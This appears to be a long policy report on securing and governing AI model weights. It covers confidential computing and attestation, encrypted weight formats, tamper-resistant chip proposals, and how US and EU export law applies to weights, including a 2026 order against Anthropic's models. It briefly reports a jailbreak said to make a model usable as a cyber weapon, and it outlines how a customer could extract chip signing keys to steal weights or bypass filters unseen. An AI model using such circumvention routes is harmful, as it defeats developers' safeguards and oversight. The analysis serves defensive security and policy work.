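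Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep the weights hidden from the owner and administrators of the machine that runs them. The processor encrypts part of the machine's memory with keys that these people never have, and it works on the readable weights only inside that protected area. It can also sign a report of the software it has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check the software before sending a secret. This check is called attestation.

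### One request for a key

Suppose the hospital wants to start a developer's model on its own servers. The table simplifies the sequence in Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

| Step | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|
| The developer encrypts the weights, builds the software that will run them, and sets the conditions for releasing the key | The developer, not to hide anything in the software that leaks patient data |
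| The hospital's data centre starts the software in protected memory | The data centre, but only to keep the machine running |
| A checking service sends a random number, and the processors return signed reports that include it | The chip makers, to have kept the signing keys secret and designed the protection properly |
| The checking service compares the reports with a list of approved hardware and software | Whoever runs the service and keeps the list |
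| A key server sends the key into the protected memory | The key holder, to refuse everyone else |
| The software decrypts the weights and starts answering requests | The developer, for having written software without exploitable faults |

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The checking service also rejects a machine that has unexpected firmware or a disabled security feature. The key server sends nothing without the checking service's approval.

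The chip makers have a larger role than the table shows. The hospital's server would have a main processor from Intel or AMD and graphics processors from Nvidia, each with its own signing key. Intel and Nvidia also run checking services, as Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes, so the company that made a chip may also vouch for it.

The key holder could be the developer, a third party or a department of the hospital. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that the design does not protect against a compromised key administrator or malicious software from the developer. It suggests source-code reviews and outside audits where software handles customers' data.

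### Expiry and refusal

A developer that controls the key server can refuse to release the key again, for example when a licence runs out. But Nvidia describes attestation as typically a single check at startup, so refusing the key stops the hospital from restarting the model but doesn't stop a copy already running. To cut off access sooner, the developer would have to write the software to check for permission at intervals and shut down without it. The hospital couldn't remove this feature, because altered software would fail the next attestation.

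In the same way, the developer can refuse keys for an outdated version or require the model to run with its filters on. It therefore keeps most of the powers it would lose by publishing the weights, but it cannot monitor use. In Nvidia's design, the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers, and Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* keeps both out of the audit records. This suits the hospital, but it also means the developer may never know if a user finds a way around the filters.

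### Encryption without special hardware

An encrypted model could be hosted on a public site such as Hugging Face. Zhu, Li and colleagues designed a file format that stores the conditions of use and the key server's address in the file itself. Anyone can copy the file, but only approved users get the key. The largest model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, took 95 seconds to load when encrypted, compared with 41 seconds or less from an ordinary file. Copying data accounted for more of the extra time than decryption did.

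The format can require attestation but doesn't have to. Without protected memory, an approved user's computer holds the decrypted weights while the model runs, so the format blocks unapproved users but doesn't stop an approved user from saving the weights.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a different scheme, in which the developer holds back a small set of the model's most influential weights as the key. The model works poorly without them. Authorised updates change only these weights, so the developer can improve the model without unlocking the rest. The scheme has the same weakness, since anyone with the key has a complete model. The paper also doesn't analyse attackers who know how the developer chose the key weights.

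### The cost in speed

Confidential computing now reduces speed only a little if engineers set up the software well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with and without it on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four chips and about 3% slower on eight. Training on eight chips was 10% to 13% slower because the chips exchange a lot of data over encrypted links.

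Poorly configured software lost 30% to 40% of its speed with protection on. Protection adds about 12 millionths of a second to each task that the main processor sends to a graphics chip, and each step of a model's answer may require hundreds of tasks. In one test with about 181 tasks per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the tasks, the slowdown fell to 4%.

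Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, so they benefit from low figures, but other researchers have also found small performance losses. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% on the older H100 chip, which shrank as the chip handled more text at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. Hosts that often switch between models may lose more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an experiment by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues in which unprotected machines swapped models faster.

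None of these figures covers a model as large as Kimi K3. The largest model Asad and Grunseid tested had 397 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as Kimi K3. Their eight chips had roughly 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory in total. Kimi K3's files take up 1,560 gigabytes, so it would need at least a second server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure protected traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle efficiently.

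### Products and prototypes

In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues call parameter encryption and key management on graphics chips promising, but write that nobody has yet demonstrated them at the scale of a frontier model.

Google's Gemini comes closest to a counterexample. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that in August 2025 Google released a version of its on-premises cloud system that runs Gemini 2.5 Pro in customers' own data centres, with confidential computing on both kinds of processor. Nvidia says the system can also run at sites cut off from outside networks. But Google Cloud manages the infrastructure, and the announcements present confidential computing mainly as protection for customers' data. They give no evidence that the weights would be safe from a customer determined to extract them.

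ElevenLabs, which makes speech models, also lets customers run them on their own servers. Fortanix's *Confidential AI for AI Model Owners*, a page advertising the key-release software used for this, quotes one of its engineers on serving governments, hospitals and banks this way.

Other products use the same hardware to protect customers' data from the model provider. The Canadian company Cohere launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read customers' data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). The service is evidence that confidential computing works commercially, but not that it stops people who hold a copy of a model's weights from reading them.

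In the same month, the security company OPAQUE released its Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that lets a developer specify where its weights can be decrypted and withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an H100 and on protected Intel and AMD servers, but the public version is only a developer preview. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, found that the preview's demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and that its 91 tests check the code's logic but not a real graphics chip.

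### When the holder owns the machine

Researchers have broken the protection on processors of this kind, sometimes with physical access and sometimes through software alone. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that copying memory yields only encrypted data, but this is true only of simpler attacks. Nvidia's design is not meant to protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are information leaks through such things as timing.

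The exclusion matters more here than in most uses of confidential computing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends the technology to protect weights from intruders who break into a developer's servers, where the owner of the machine wants the protection to work. A customer who wants to steal the weights, by contrast, has the machine in its own building and can attack it unguarded for as long as it likes.

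The thief may need to succeed only once. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an approved chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's signing key. A key server could therefore send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, where the thief could save the readable weights and keep using them after the expiry date.

Encryption should still make a leak less likely at each organisation that holds the model. It can stop a curious administrator, or a burglar who takes a disk, from reading the weights. But it is a poor reason to send a dangerous model to an organisation that a developer wouldn't otherwise trust, especially one with a government's resources.

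### Rules built into chips

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware meant to resist tampering even by governments. In their design, called FlexHEG, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that can examine everything going in and out. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can also disable the chip permanently.

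The second processor could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved devices, with its safeguards in place. It could also check a chip's approximate location, or block large computations unless the user has a current licence. To keep the rules up to date, it could disable the chip unless the owner installs regular updates, for example every three months. The chip's owner, one government or a group of governments could set the rules.

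Gomes would use such chips without locking the weights. People could still download, study and change a model, while the hardware recorded training runs and limited the computing available to anyone who didn't submit to attestation. This would preserve much more of the value of open weights. But it depends on chips that most people don't have, and anyone could run the same weights on older ones. Gomes lists old hardware among the unsolved problems, along with civil liberties and running attestation at scale.

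Such a chip also can't detect the purpose of a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software flaws, which looks the same whether the user means to fix them or exploit them. They acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing could be badly abused, and suggest requiring several major states to approve any rule.

FlexHEG remains a proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the devices "conceptual hardware modules" and recommends also pursuing simpler measures, such as offline licences for chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect it to take several years, and early versions may be less secure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers quicker routes, including new firmware and parts added to existing machines.

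Confidential computing did not yet work across several graphics chips in April 2025, but by June 2026 Asad and Grunseid had measured it on eight. Building an enclosure that can withstand attack in a government laboratory is a much harder engineering problem.

### Licensed local hosting

Locking a model removes much of what people want from open weights. In Nvidia's design, the customer never sees the weights or the model's internal workings, so researchers can't study them independently. The developer could include tools for particular studies, but it would then decide which questions researchers can investigate.

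The developer also decides what customers can change. It could let the hospital fine-tune the model inside protected memory, with roughly the training overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured. The hospital couldn't merge the model with another, compress it to run on a smaller machine or remove its safeguards unless the developer's software allowed it. For a dangerous model, the purpose of the lock is to stop customers from removing the safeguards.

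Offline use is possible if the key server is on the customer's premises, as in Nvidia's design. The developer then has less power to refuse a key, because it can't reach the server to change the conditions. If the key server is elsewhere, a lost connection, a commercial dispute or the developer's bankruptcy can prevent a restart and leave the customer with files it can't open. Governments that want open weights in order to avoid foreign suppliers would be particularly exposed to these risks.

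Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer could give another country permanent, private use of a locked model. The country would then not depend on the key holder, but the developer would lose the power to withdraw the model.

Distributing encrypted weights with keys held in hardware amounts to licensed local hosting, not an open-weight release. Even if anyone can download the encrypted file, people can use the weights only on the key holder's terms. *Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), which seeks to combine wide distribution with control by the owner, uses the term "open access" instead. Nvidia's comparison also lists confidential computing separately from open weights.

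A locked model may be an improvement for a hospital that would otherwise have to send its records to a hosted service. It could also suit a developer that considers a model too risky to publish but is willing to let approved customers run it.

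## How US export law applies to weights

A developer that sends weights, encrypted or not, to a hospital abroad may need permission from its own government. In the United States, the main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They apply to software and information as well as physical goods. Cremean (2026) notes that they can restrict transfers to both foreign people and foreign countries.

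### From item to licence

Suppose a company in Texas wants to send a file to a customer in Brazil. It works through three steps:

1. **Coverage.** The company checks whether the file is "subject to the EAR". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and some foreign-made items that contain or depend on controlled US technology. If the file is outside the rules, the company can stop here.
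2. **Classification.** BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with its own code. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is called "EAR99".
3. **Licence requirement.** Whether the company needs a licence depends on the code, the country, the recipient and the intended use. EAR99 items can go to most countries without one, but not to embargoed countries, to certain blacklisted recipients or for uses such as making chemical weapons.

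US-origin weights remain subject to US export law after they leave the country. If the Brazilian customer forwards them to Dubai, that is a "reexport", and the same three steps apply.

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for certain transactions by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

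### Exports, deemed exports and releases

Sending an item out of the United States by any means, including emailing a file, is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For example, an American laboratory that shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer on a work visa has exported it to Canada.

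A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or learns of either through a spoken or written exchange. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people can't easily read.

It isn't obvious which of these categories weights belong to. People can't read them, which makes them resemble object code. But BIS's short-lived classification code for weights was in the list's "technology" group, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. If a court disagreed and treated weights as object code, sharing them with foreign staff in California would not count as an export, though emailing them to Toronto would be an export either way.

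Sending or storing encrypted files abroad doesn't count as an export if the encryption is strong and unbroken from sender to recipient, and if nobody intentionally stores the files in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. But a company that knowingly provides a key needs the same permission it would need to send the decrypted files. If a US developer let a foreign hospital run encrypted weights, the law would apply mainly to the key. It is unclear whether sending a key into protected memory "releases" weights that no person can read. This may not matter much, because a separate provision gives software licence keys the same classification as the software they unlock.

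### The published exclusion

Most technology and software falls outside the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. The section lists posting on a website open to the public as one way to do this. The exclusion does not depend on what the file can do or who downloads it. Weights that a US developer posts on Hugging Face under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence clearly qualify.

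Gated downloads and restrictive licences are harder to classify. Microsoft told the government in 2024 that a model must be available "without limitation on distribution" to count as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). By that test, the weights of AlphaFold 3 are not published, because recipients may not share them. Weights behind a gate that approves everyone automatically might count as published, because the rule accepts subscriptions that anyone can obtain. They probably don't count if the developer chooses who gets access. OpenRAIL licences fall in between, because they let anyone pass the model on but only with the same use restrictions.

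A controlled repository therefore loses the exclusion, and each delivery of weights to an approved user abroad is an export. This adds little burden while the weights are EAR99. But if the government later listed the model or sent a letter, the repository might need a licence for every foreign user. A developer that had posted an equally capable model for everyone would need none, so the law in this respect favours the less cautious developer.

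The exclusion has two exceptions. One covers some encryption software. The other, which BIS added in 2020, covers files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. The firearm exception is the more relevant precedent for weights because it keeps a file under control based on what the file does when loaded into a machine. BIS could add a similar exception for weights by amending the regulation, but the August 2026 text contains none. A November 2026 rule amended other provisions in the same part of the regulations, but its summary mentions no change to the exclusion.

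### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The new code, 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and required a licence for every destination, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It did not cover open-weight models, so a company could publish the weights of a model of any size without a licence but needed one to send closed weights above the threshold to a single customer abroad. The rule could reduce theft and private transfers of the most valuable models, but it could not prevent their open release.

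The rule also applied to weights produced abroad in facilities that used controlled US chips or computers, and it expressly included fine-tuned or compressed versions. Few export rules have tried to cover a model's derivatives in this way.

BIS never enforced any of the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. That document tightens controls on chips, and its summary lists no replacement for 4E091. The weights of an ordinary commercial model are therefore probably EAR99 today.

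### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to export or reexport two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, or to transfer them within a foreign country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included access by any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

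Rozenshtein sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what prompted the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards, that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

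Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and its legal basis looked odd. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one provision the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered all foreign nationals and didn't identify any military-intelligence use. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

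The order quickly drew objections. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the Office of Rep. Liccardo wrote that the order seemed to be a significant new use of export powers, with consequences for the whole industry. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in federal court in Washington, arguing that using a model over the internet is not a release and that the law protects a model's answers as informational material.

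The government then retreated in two stages. A letter of 26 June said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The exemption extended to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. By 1 July, when Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported the news, Commerce was lifting the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him. (Diversion means that an item ends up with someone who shouldn't have it.)

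The withdrawal may have made the lawsuit moot, in which case the case won't settle whether the order was lawful. The episode also produced no standard for future decisions. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the decision or needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set proper criteria and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

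### Whether using a hosted model is a release

The order was weakest in its application to ordinary users, who never receive the weights. The best evidence against applying it to them is BIS's own past opinions. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes opinions from 2009 and 2014 that the EAR do not cover providing computing power through the cloud. BIS has also said that a company makes no export when it hosts commercial software on a US server and lets people abroad use it, provided that they can't download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it reveals nothing.

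In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled US technology. Its passage suggests that lawmakers see a gap in existing law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the growing interest in remote access as a step beyond the older focus on shipments.

The government could most plausibly reply that distillation, or training another model on the first model's answers, might eventually transfer much of what the weights contain. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet handing object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export. If that possibility doesn't count, it is hard to see why distillation should. The comparison is persuasive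 for a single customer asking ordinary questions, but less so for a company that submits millions of questions to copy the model.

A narrower theory concerns the model's answers. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and it makes no difference whether a person or a machine wrote it. An answer that explained how to build controlled equipment could therefore itself be an export. The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam works, tested whether public frontier models could produce information that the State Department's separate arms-export rules would probably control. According to an article in Just Security, the results show that the concern is not hypothetical. This theory would justify filtering particular answers better than banning foreign users, and the June letter did not rely on it. It also applies poorly to downloaded copies, because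 when someone in Jakarta runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody in the United States sends the answer.

Weights are a much clearer case, because whoever has them has the model. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would mostly affect the developer's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the model's faults. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, claim that such a control would lock out most engineers at US laboratories, since up to 70% of the technical staff at leading ones are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule doesn't count as foreign persons.

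### One file, three acts

Suppose an American developer has just finished training a model. Its weights are in one file, which nobody outside the company has seen, and BIS has sent no letter.

| What the developer does | Is it an export under the EAR? | Does it need a licence in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the file on a public website | The file leaves the EAR once it is public | No |
| Emails the file to a colleague in India | Yes | Probably not, if the weights are EAR99 |
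| Answers a prompt from a user in India on its own servers | Probably not, because the file doesn't move | No, unless the answer itself contains controlled technology |

**Posting the file.** Until the file is public, it is subject to the EAR, like everything else in the United States. It is unclear whether the developer could still rely on the exclusion if BIS learned of the plan and demanded a licence the day before release.

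The developer has a good argument from the text, which requires only that the public can get the file and doesn't mention who approved it. Older official guidance supports this. The questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) applied to technology that "has been or will be published", which suggests that the exclusion protects the act of publishing too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a grant requirement that the Department of Energy clear a paper before publication doesn't bring the paper under the EAR, although a researcher who ignored the requirement could face penalties under other laws.

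BIS could reply that the Energy Department's condition came from a grant, whereas its own letter would be an order under the EAR, issued while the EAR still applied. Wiley also reports that BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. However, only the special definition for encryption software says so expressly, and the lack of similar wording in the general definition helps the developer. If BIS won the argument, it would have the odd result that only the person who posted the file could be punished, while everyone who copied it would be free to share it.

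The June letter didn't test any of this, because Anthropic was not publishing weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion anyway, but this seems doubtful because customers could use Fable but could not obtain the model or pass it on. A developer that planned to publish would also have a free-speech defence. The main precedent is the encryption case *Bernstein*, though Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

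Emailing the weights to a colleague abroad is an export, whether or not the developer plans to publish them later. If the colleague works in Boston on a visa, it is a deemed export, unless weights count as object code. An "is informed" letter could require a licence for either, and the developer would have few grounds for arguing that no export had taken place. The exclusion for published material also covers a manuscript, "computer-readable dataset" or similar work sent to a foreign co-author or reviewer with the intention of publishing it. Weights sent with a draft paper might qualify, if they count as such a work.

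For a developer answering prompts from foreign users, the main legal risk comes from outside the EAR. Treasury Department sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so serving a prohibited customer there could be unlawful even if no export takes place. Under the EAR, the developer's position depends on whether BIS keeps to its old opinions. The June letter departed from them without explanation. The November rule did not resolve the matter, because it restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent computing power to certain customers but does not declare the remote use itself to be an export.

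### Notice instead of permission

The government can keep some oversight of published material without requiring approval, as it does with encryption code. In the 1990s a US developer generally needed a licence to post strong encryption source code online. From 2000 developers could post it as soon as they had emailed the government the web address or a copy of the code. Since March 2021, BIS has required this notice only for "non-standard" cryptography, which broadly means methods that are secret or that no recognised standards body has adopted.

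Published encryption source code stays subject to the EAR until the developer meets the notice conditions. BIS could easily apply the same mechanism to weights by making the exclusion for very capable models conditional on an email with the model's web address, file hashes and test results. This would require very little work from developers, and the government would at least know what American companies had released.

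Notice on the day of posting, however, would come too late to prevent harm. Encryption code mostly protected people, so a late warning did little damage. For a model that can attack networks, officials would want the weights some weeks in advance, and they might use that time to send an "is informed" letter. A duty to notify could then become, in practice, a duty to ask permission. In 2021, BIS dropped the notification duty for routine encryption cases and kept it for unusual ones. A rule for weights could likewise cover only models above a capability threshold.

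The encryption rules also describe a light way of screening downloads. For certain products, a website can take adequate precautions by checking that the downloader's address doesn't belong to a foreign government, warning that export rules apply, and asking the downloader to confirm that no government will use the software. Downloaders can pass these checks much more easily than a controlled repository's review, partly because it is much easier to lie.

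### Public-domain software in EU law

The European Union's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation similarly exempts software "in the public domain" from its control list, meaning software available without restrictions on passing it on. Copyright restrictions don't count, so software can still qualify if its licence only requires people to keep a copyright notice. Unlike the US rules, the EU exemption covers public encryption software without requiring anyone to notify the authorities.

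EU law also has no general deemed-export rule. A laboratory in Paris can usually give weights to an Indian engineer on its staff without making an export, but making them available online to someone in India is an export. The EU exemption may be narrower in one respect than the American exclusion, which places published software entirely outside the EAR. The EU exemption only limits the list of controlled items, and the regulation also lets governments require licences for unlisted items meant for uses such as weapons of mass destruction.

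### Chokepoints and equal models abroad

Khawam's case for export controls depends on chokepoints, which exist only where an identifiable company still controls something that others need. Under the rules described here, the most likely chokepoints are unpublished weights, advanced chips and hosted services.

The legal case is strongest for unpublished weights that a company sends to someone in particular. The November rule shows how far BIS is willing to go in controlling chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion,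 with an exemption for US-owned customers.

Controls on chips can slow the training of the next model and limit how many people can run the largest existing ones, but they do little to stop someone from running a compressed model on a laptop. An August 2026 article in Just Security is roughly right to argue that controls at chokepoints such as chip-making equipment can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI when open-weight releases spread the work around the world.

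Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that denial backfires. The day after the June order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model customers could use across borders. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024, and about 61% of the traffic among the top models by mid-2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed despite three years of chip controls.

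Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Z.AI can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order can have affected at most its timing and advertising. Most of the growth on OpenRouter probably came before June and may owe more to price. We also can't tell from a narrowing gap how wide it would have been without the controls. Their argument about trust is more convincing. A foreign bank that lost Fable without warning has a good reason to keep a model on its own servers, whatever the quality of the alternatives.

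The existence of equal models abroad is a stronger objection to controls on American open weights specifically. If an equally good Chinese model can be downloaded for free, the foreign user loses almost nothing and the American developer loses its users. The objection is much weaker for a model that is clearly ahead of anything public, because keeping its weights in the United States could give defenders some time. Another article in Just Security argues that controls on American open weights would force developers to verify users' identities, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

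How much time also depends on Beijing. In July 2026 the Chinese government was apparently considering its own export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models (Uren 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). If it adopted them, American controls on weights would have far more effect.

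## Limits on foreign open-weight models

US export controls govern what leaves the country, so they did not keep Kimi K3 out. Developers in the United States could copy, modify and share the weights like anyone else when Moonshot published them on 27 July 2026, as Feng, Chang and Shen (2026) report in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. A government that wants to limit a foreign model has to restrict the domestic companies that buy or host it, or the developer's supply of computing power.

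### What each measure reaches

| Measure | What it reaches | Effect on a copy already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their suppliers | They may have to stop using it; nobody else does |
| Entity List | Exports to the developer | None |
| Financial sanctions | Payments to the developer and other dealings with it | Probably little, unless the user needs a separate agreement with the developer |
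| Supply-chain rules | Dealings in technology from a "foreign adversary", possibly including its use | Could make some uses unlawful |
| Security demands on hosts | Companies that sell access to the model | A host may have to test, disclose or drop it; private copies are unaffected |
| Limits on computing power | The developer's training and hosting | None |

A procurement ban is the simplest limit legally, because a government can choose what it buys. On 1 October 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models made by "foreign entities of concern". The ban would also cover software built on those models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), so an American company could not sell an agency a product that relied on one. Agencies would have to remove such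 software from their existing systems, with limited exceptions for purposes such as security research.

The Senate's annual defence bill has a similar section for the Defense Department. It names ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and also covers models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation. Both measures were still proposals in mid-October.

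The department would struggle to enforce the distillation clause by testing, since a distilled model contains none of the original's weights. It would rely largely on contractors' declarations. But a contractor that knowingly makes a false declaration to get paid risks heavy penalties under the False Claims Act, so the ban could work without a test that detects every derivative. Zhou adds that companies selling to the government may cut back on Chinese models more generally to be safe.

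The Entity List, which is part of US export law, restricts what people can send to a listed company. It doesn't forbid Americans to receive anything from the company, including model weights. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) wrongly describes a listing as a step that would effectively block American access to a company's technology without a licence. Commerce put Z.AI, then usually called Zhipu, on the list in January 2025, and Americans could still download GLM-5.3 nineteen months later. A listing does make it harder for the developer to buy American chips, and cautious companies may stop dealing with the developer altogether.

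Sanctions go further, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the Treasury freeze a foreign company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. Sanctions on Moonshot would make it unlawful to sign the separate agreement that its licence for Kimi K3 requires from large hosts. A large host's copy would still run, but the host would have no right to use it commercially. A small start-up needs no such agreement and could probably keep using the model, although the Treasury might argue that Moonshot keeps a property interest in every licensed copy.

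The same Act bars the president from using these powers to restrict imports of "informational materials". Courts have not tested whether model weights qualify. In 2020 a federal judge blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok partly because of this exception, and a finished file that anyone can download looks more like a publication than an app does.

Of the government's existing powers, the supply-chain rules come closest to a ban on private use. A 2019 executive order lets the government prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, and it defines transactions to include use. In 2024 Commerce used this power to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating existing copies. Customers who kept using the software faced no penalty, but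 the order still worked because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A similar order against Moonshot would achieve much less, because weights keep working without updates. The rules rest on the same Act as sanctions, so a company could also use the informational-materials exception to challenge them.

A government could also require hosts on its territory to meet security conditions, such as testing a foreign model before selling access to it. These conditions would not apply to people who run their own copies.

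### The US debate after Kimi K3

On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Axios reported that the Trump administration was again looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* lists the options as regulatory pressure, procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List.

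*Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) suggests in its headline that downloadable weights could make an outright ban almost impossible to enforce. This is true for hobbyists but less so for businesses. A ban could force American cloud providers and Hugging Face to drop the models, and few large companies would build a product on a model they could not legally use.

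On 22 July Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable on an industrial scale to build Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Bessent also said that the government had found traces of American models' watermarks in Chinese ones, according to the Chinese-language site 华侨网 (2026, *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普*). Such traces are technically possible because watermarks can survive distillation.

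Researchers disputed the accusation because Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, 15 days after Anthropic restored public access to Fable. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI said that distillation alone could not have produced a frontier model so quickly. The timing is good evidence that Moonshot did not train most of Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. It doesn't rule out some distillation late in training, or earlier distillation, since customers had also used Fable before Anthropic switched it off in June.

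Start-ups sent the first of two open letters on 22 July, when a new group called the Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Kratsios. Its 179 signatories warned that cutting American start-ups off from models available abroad would "function as a tax on intelligence" (quoted in TechCentral.ie's *US v China*). *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton among the supporters. They wanted targeted safeguards instead of a ban. Suhail Doshi, the founder of the AI infrastructure company Particle, predicted that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business at once. That is probably too gloomy, since many could switch to American open-weight models or pay more for closed ones, but companies with thin margins might not survive the change.

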